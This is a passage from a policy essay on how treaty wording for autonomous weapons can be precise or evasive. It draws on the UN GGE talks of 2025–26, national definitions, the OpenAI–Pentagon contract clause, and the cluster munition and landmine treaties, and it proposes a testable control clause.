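These measures do not cover how strict a rule is. A treaty that let autonomous weapons operate across 10,000 square kilometres for up to a week would be precise and enforceable in court, but it would restrain hardly anyone.

### Definitions that leave weapons out

A government can accept a strict rule without giving up any of its weapons if the rule's definition covers only weapons that nobody has. For much of the 2010s, British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Ministers could then say that Britain had no autonomous weapons and no plans to develop any. Under that definition, the Harpy would not have counted as autonomous, although it chooses which radar to dive onto.

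Other governments mostly used a simpler definition. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an article published by Air University, traces the most common one to the American directive of 2012, under which the only test is whether a weapon selects and engages targets by itself. In 2018 a House of Lords committee told the British government that its definition was out of step with those of most other governments. The Ministry of Defence later dropped that definition, but in 2023 another Lords committee was still urging the government to adopt a working one.

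The British test would also work poorly today, because language models can now follow loosely worded instructions. A drone that carried one might count as autonomous, while a cruder and more dangerous munition would not.

China proposed five characteristics in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks:

- The weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
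- Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition, an army can keep it outside the definition by fitting an off switch. The fourth characteristic describes an indiscriminate weapon, which IHL already prohibits. China said at the time that it supported a ban on using such weapons, but under this definition the ban would have added almost nothing to existing law.

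Paragraph 25 of the UN group's 2026 report avoids these problems because it covers weapons based on what they are "capable of", so an army can't exempt a weapon by calling it defensive. In a United Nations transcript, the chair noted that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

The paragraph is less clear about which components count as part of a weapon. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas the chair's earlier wording, which Aurel Sari (2026) quotes in a working paper, required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari explains the difference in EJIL: Talk! with the example of a military weather station. The station may send data to a missile battery, but the two are not functionally integrated because the battery can fire without it, though they might still be "operating together".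 The chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, which Sari doubts.

Suppose a satellite finds a column of vehicles, a server on another continent picks one, and a missile hits it. The next day, a different sensor and a different server do the same jobs. Under a broad reading of the definition, everything that could take part is a component of an autonomous weapon, and the army may have to put all of it through a weapons review. Under a narrow reading, these are separate systems, none of which finds, selects and attacks a target by itself. The narrow reading fits the wording poorly, but a government could use it to try to avoid the review, and probably no court would correct it.

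Paragraph 25 also refers to engaging a target in a way that "results in loss of life". Read alone, this phrase could exclude a strike on an empty radar station. States have argued about lethality for a decade. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists China, India, Russia and the United States among those that wanted to keep the word "lethal", and Brazil, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland among those that thought it unnecessary. The chair's recorded understanding is that any system capable of causing loss of life counts, however an army uses it. That reading is sensible, but it appears in the meeting's record and not in the paragraph.

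The chair explained that another phrase, "specific group of targets", means a group the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a class of objects from which the weapon selects. But this does not settle the case of the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

### Words such as "appropriate"

Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, human judgement and control should be "context-appropriate". People should be able to anticipate a weapon's effects "adequately" and deactivate it in a "timely manner", and the weapon should not "significantly" change its own mission parameters.

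Under the invented figures used earlier, the munition that searched 100 square kilometres for howitzers over six hours was almost certain to mistake at least one civilian vehicle for a target. A defence minister could say that using it was appropriate during an enemy offensive, that planners had adequately anticipated some mistakes, and that its shutdown after six hours was timely. Critics could call each claim unreasonable, but they could not point to a limit that the army had exceeded.

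The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the September talks, shows delegates arguing over such words. The ICRC said that the proposed control measures set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or time. It added that some measures required only that a user *can* do something, and that further dilution could make them meaningless. Israel wanted the list of measures to begin with "can include, where appropriate, the following". Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked turning essential safeguards into options.

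Norway praised the chair's introduction to the list because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This wording was useful in diplomacy because both sides could accept it, but it would be much less useful to a commander who needs to know whether to follow the measures.

Replacing one qualifier with another seldom helps. The chair changed "substantially" to "material" because he found "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous, according to a United Nations transcript of 3 September. But an engineer cannot tell from either word whether a munition that extends its own search from 30 minutes to 35 has made a prohibited change.

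General words can also replace concrete ones. Norway and Nigeria asked the group to restore a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered this but wanted the text to be as concrete as possible. The final report does not contain the limit, according to 한겨레21.

Some qualifiers are reasonable, because no weapon is perfectly predictable. Türkiye told the talks that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. In a United Nations transcript, another delegation suggested that a system should be "sufficiently or adequately" predictable to inform human judgement. That is better than "predictable" alone because it states what the predictability is for, but drafters could also name the tests that a weapon must pass.

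Russia, India and Israel complained that "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. The next day, a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions based on usage in AI and robotics, but the negotiators deleted the terms instead of defining them.

### Naming someone instead of showing control

A government asked how people control a weapon may name the officer responsible for it. The December draft makes this answer easier because its first measure for ensuring control is that armies operate the weapons "under a responsible chain of command and control", and its section on accountability uses nearly the same phrase.

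A chain of command determines who gives orders and who answers for them. The captain who launched the munition that hit the bus was in such a chain, but this did not help the captain see the bus or divert the munition. Relying on a chain of command is attractive partly because states find responsibility easier to agree on. Work (2021) recalls in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that states agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility, although they still had no shared definition of the weapons.

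The first measure in the December draft called for a chain of command and for a human to assess the legal obligations. In September, Israel said that combining the two was confusing and proposed keeping only the first sentence. If that was still the sentence about the chain of command, a chain of command alone would have satisfied the measure after the edit.

The chair proposed a sentence saying that people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the use of the weapon will comply with IHL. Pakistan warned that this determination could replace control, because a state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not constrain the weapon. Pakistan distinguished *care*, or how a commander behaves, from *capacity*, or what the commander is able to do.

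Ireland, Norway and others wanted people to remain able to act on their judgements while the weapon operates. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which is impossible in air defence because threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that people must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires them to make one. This seems right. The crew of a ship's gun can make the judgement when they switch it on, but the operators of a munition that flies for hours over a road may have to judge again when traffic appears.

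A useful rule would require establishing who is responsible for the weapon and, separately, what that person could have done to stop it and how late they could have done so.

### Agreeing with an interpretation attached

On the last day of the September talks, Türkiye said it was ready to join the consensus and explained how it interpreted the text. In its view, the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control. It read paragraphs that use "must" as reflecting only the obligations each state already has, and did not accept that they reflect customary law that binds all states.

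Under the UN paragraph on weapons reviews, for example, states "must" conduct them. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains this duty, and does not treat the UN paragraph as evidence of a customary duty. On Türkiye's own reading, therefore, the word "must" gives it no new obligation.

States joining a treaty sometimes attach a *reservation*, a formal statement that excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for them. Türkiye's statement could later have a similar effect, although it is not a reservation because the report is not a treaty. If the wording goes into a treaty and turns out to be ambiguous, lawyers may consult the records of the negotiations, and Türkiye asked the chair to include its statement in the record. Precise wording, such as a limit of four square kilometres, would leave less room for this because no one could plausibly say that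 it sets no new standard.

The statement was open, and its legal argument is respectable, since no rule of IHL mentions human control. According to Reaching Critical Will, the United States made a similar point in 2025, and the United Kingdom acknowledged it but replied that human control is essential to obeying the law.

Türkiye and the ICRC both say that control is not a new standard. Türkiye used this idea to avoid a substantial duty of control, while the ICRC holds that existing law already includes one. At the September talks, the ICRC said that IHL already requires people to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons in each attack. Both could accept the text because it did not specify how much control existing law requires.

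### Clauses that defer to other rules

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to provide AI models for classified work at the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which bars the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published contract language is narrower. It says that the AI will not independently direct such weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

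The US Department of Defense writes its own policy, so it largely decides what the clause prohibits. Its current policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate" human judgment but has no general requirement for human control. Nuclear weapons are probably the clearest case the clause would cover, since American policy has called for keeping a human in the loop for them. It is hard to name a conventional weapon that the clause would certainly prohibit.

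Policies can also change. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so the department would have to keep meeting the current standards even if it later loosened them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that this appears to be wrong, citing 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and the foundational treatise on American contract law. The published wording supports that argument. The sentence on testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control gives no date for any law or policy. Drafters who want to freeze a rule can specify a date, as Senator Schiff's bill does by referring to the 2020 principles as they stood on a particular day.

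The dispute matters because the White House ordered an update of the directive in June. But even if OpenAI is right, the contract preserves a policy that never required human control in most cases.

OpenAI also relies on technical protections, which are easier to check than the clause. It provides its models only through the cloud and not on devices such as drones, runs its own safety software, and has security-cleared staff working with the government. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a cloud model, but a networked weapon might be able to. If a cloud model picked vehicles and sent their coordinates to missiles without human intervention, it could be part of an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25. OpenAI says its safeguards would prevent this. If the department broke the contract, the remedy OpenAI names is termination. OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to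 every AI company, so the wording could affect other companies' contracts too.

Diplomats used a similar technique in Geneva. Earlier drafts prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. The United States objected that this duplicated another clause requiring states to use the weapons in accordance with international law. Israel argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the available information, and does not make anticipating a weapon's effects a condition of using it. Austria found the objections hard to understand because the prohibition had long been in the draft and no one had challenged it.

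The final report omits the prohibition, according to 한겨레21, although Türkiye's list of paragraphs had suggested that it remained until the last day. The prohibition was the nearest substitute for the deleted word "predictable". A general duty to obey the law still covers such attacks in theory, but with a specific clause, an army knows what obeying the law involves and other states have something definite to ask about.

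### A rule that an inspector can check

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, bans weapons that scatter small bombs, or submunitions. Many of these fail to explode on landing and kill civilians later. The treaty exempts a munition that meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
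- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

An inspector can open a shell to count and weigh its submunitions. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell carries two and qualifies for the exemption, while the American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small warheads and does not.

Negotiators could have exempted "reliable" munitions instead. Supporters of one widely used submunition, the M85, claimed that only about 1% failed to explode, but researchers who studied its use in Lebanon in 2006 put the figure closer to 10%. A rule based on reliability would have led to arguments about whose tests to believe, which a rule based on a count avoids.

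The exemption also shows how a precise rule can go wrong. SMArt submunitions descend by parachute, scan the ground with sensors, and fire at a vehicle they recognise. They select their own targets, so they are small autonomous weapons. The negotiators were mainly worried about scattered and unexploded bombs, so they counted the ability to detect a target in a munition's favour.

### Rewriting a control clause

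The December draft recommends ensuring that a weapon's effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use", including through limits on targets, duration, area and the number of attacks. A testable version, for attacks on ground targets only, might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative.

1. Before each launch, a named commander must sign an order that confines the weapon to an area of at most 4 square kilometres with no inhabited buildings. The unit must have observed the whole area within the previous 30 minutes.
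2. The weapon must disable itself no later than 30 minutes after launch.
3. It may attack only tanks, self-propelled howitzers and military radars, and only types that the state has tested it against in similar weather and terrain.
4. It may make one attack, meaning one detonation. Every weapon needs its own order.
5. Its software must be unable to change these limits. If the weapon cannot tell where it is, it must disable itself.
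6. The state must keep the order, the software version, the test results and any video for ten years, and show them to the treaty's inspectors within 90 days of a request.

The third item follows the ICRC in allowing only targets that are military objectives by nature. The last item would work better if the army also sealed the records before launch, as in the verification schemes that use hashes.

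| Limit | What an inspector could check | What a state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The coordinates in the order, satellite images of the area, and where the wreckage landed | Launch many munitions over neighbouring areas |
| Time | Whether a sample weapon disables itself on a test stand | Launch a new munition every half hour |
| Target types | The target list, and how a sample weapon behaves on a test range | Load a different list after the inspectors leave |
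| Number of attacks | Whether there is an order for every known launch | Have a commander sign hundreds of orders without reading them |
| Fixed limits | Whether the software in a sample weapon can alter its own settings | Show the inspectors a different version |
| Records | Whether the files exist and match their seals | Hide the launch, or say that a person selected the target |

An army could combine the first two methods of evasion by covering 100 square kilometres with 25 munitions and replacing them every half hour for six hours, which takes 25 × 12 = 300 munitions. Using the invented figures from earlier, each munition would encounter 2 civilian vehicles, for a total of 600, the same as one munition searching the whole area for six hours. Every launch could be legal, but the chance of at least one mistake would still be over 99%.

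The clause would still make a difference, because the army would need 300 orders and a fresh look at the ground before each launch. A unit that looked would sometimes see traffic and wait. Inspectors could catch a unit that hadn't looked by comparing the orders with the records of scouting flights and finding no flights. Drafters could also cap the combined area of the launches that one headquarters orders in a day.

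The clause covers only autonomous weapons, which leaves a bigger loophole. An army could put an officer at a console to approve a target every five seconds, call the weapon remotely controlled, and ignore all six limits. To close it, the treaty would need a companion clause specifying what a person must see, and for how long, before an approval counts as human selection of the target.

These limits would make no sense for missile defence. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) warn against one rule for every autonomous weapon and use, because milder forms of control may be enough for some defensive systems. According to PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023), existing systems of this kind are easier to control because the user is nearby and can notice changes or switch the system off, and because the targets are simple, such as projectiles in the sky. A separate clause for ships' guns could allow any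 number of attacks but require a crew on board, an off switch, and a minimum speed for targets.

### The case for vague wording

Many diplomats think agreement requires vague wording, and they have a good argument. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, explain that states often prefer less precise or less binding agreements, which have significant advantages. If the chair in Geneva had insisted on four square kilometres, he would probably have got no text at all. At the September talks, Switzerland, South Korea and Canada each said that the revised draft was not all they had wanted, but that they could support it or saw it as a possible compromise. France added that the draft was not a treaty and that states could refine it later.

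Vague agreements sometimes lead to precise ones. Two years after the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, states adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set detailed limits on particular chemicals. If they had demanded those limits in 1985, they might have reached neither agreement.

An agreement can become so vague that it settles nothing. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this happened at the Review Conference in November. Supporters of a treaty first proposed negotiating a binding protocol. During the final night this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and later an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions and to the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. the prohibitions and restrictions were gone, and the parties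 had only a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold favours a treaty, but the sequence of drafts supports the complaint about vagueness, because the parties agreed to keep talking without agreeing on what a treaty should contain.

Another argument for vague wording is that changes in technology can make specific limits outdated. In 1868, the states that signed the St Petersburg Declaration gave up explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, to spare soldiers needless suffering. At the time, that limit separated rifle bullets from artillery shells well enough. After aircraft appeared, small explosive shells became useful against machines, and armies adopted 20-millimetre shells that weighed well under 400 grams. The broader principle against needless suffering is still in force. A 30-minute limit for autonomous weapons could also become outdated if software becomes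 much better at recognising civilians, or if enemies become better at deceiving it.

Numbers can also be hard to justify. In 2011 a UN war crimes tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina partly because the trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeals judges found no adequate basis for the 200-metre threshold and acquitted him in 2012. Drafters who want a limit on area should base it on test results and be able to explain it.

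A vague rule can still restrain armies. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is "excessive" compared with the military advantage. "Excessive" is as vague as "appropriate", but armies teach the rule, lawyers advise on it before strikes, and commanders cancel attacks because of it. Unlike "context-appropriate" control, however, proportionality specifies two quantities to compare, and decades of manuals and court decisions explain how to compare them. Even so, prosecutors have rarely secured convictions on proportionality alone. Manuals and rulings could also give "appropriate" control a clearer meaning, but probably only if states published their decisions and gave somebody outside the army the power to review them.

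Crootof, who proposed war torts, offers a compromise in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). She sees benefits in leaving the term imprecise, because it has to cover new technology and attract broad support, but she wants existing humanitarian protections to set a minimum for its interpretation. A government could not, for instance, justify an indiscriminate strike on the grounds that a human had approved it. This would prevent the term from weakening the law but would not add much to it, and Türkiye could probably accept it. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box* goes further and identifies elements of a legal instrument that would require meaningful human control.

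### When precise rules do harm

A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues compare a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with an instruction to drive slowly. If people normally drive at 50 and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual, the vague instruction slows them down more. Similarly, an army that now keeps its munitions within two square kilometres might treat a limit of four square kilometres as permission to double the area.

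Precise rules can also make whatever they don't prohibit look acceptable. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed that at least 90% of anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. So states can agree on exact numbers by consensus, even in the forum that now struggles to define "appropriate". But many governments thought the rules made mines look acceptable when they should be illegal, and in 1997 they adopted a separate treaty that bans all anti-personnel mines.

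A protocol on autonomous weapons could set maximum limits on area, time and attacks, and still require commanders to use tighter ones whenever the circumstances called for it. Traffic law does the same by requiring drivers to obey both the speed limit and the ban on reckless driving. Under such a protocol, an army could not defend a strike on a bus by saying that the munition had stayed within the permitted four square kilometres.

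The parties would also need a way to update the numbers. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without negotiating a new treaty, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. A protocol on autonomous weapons could put its limits in an annex with a similar procedure. If its parties kept the CCW's practice of consensus instead, a single government satisfied with a limit of four square kilometres could block any reduction.
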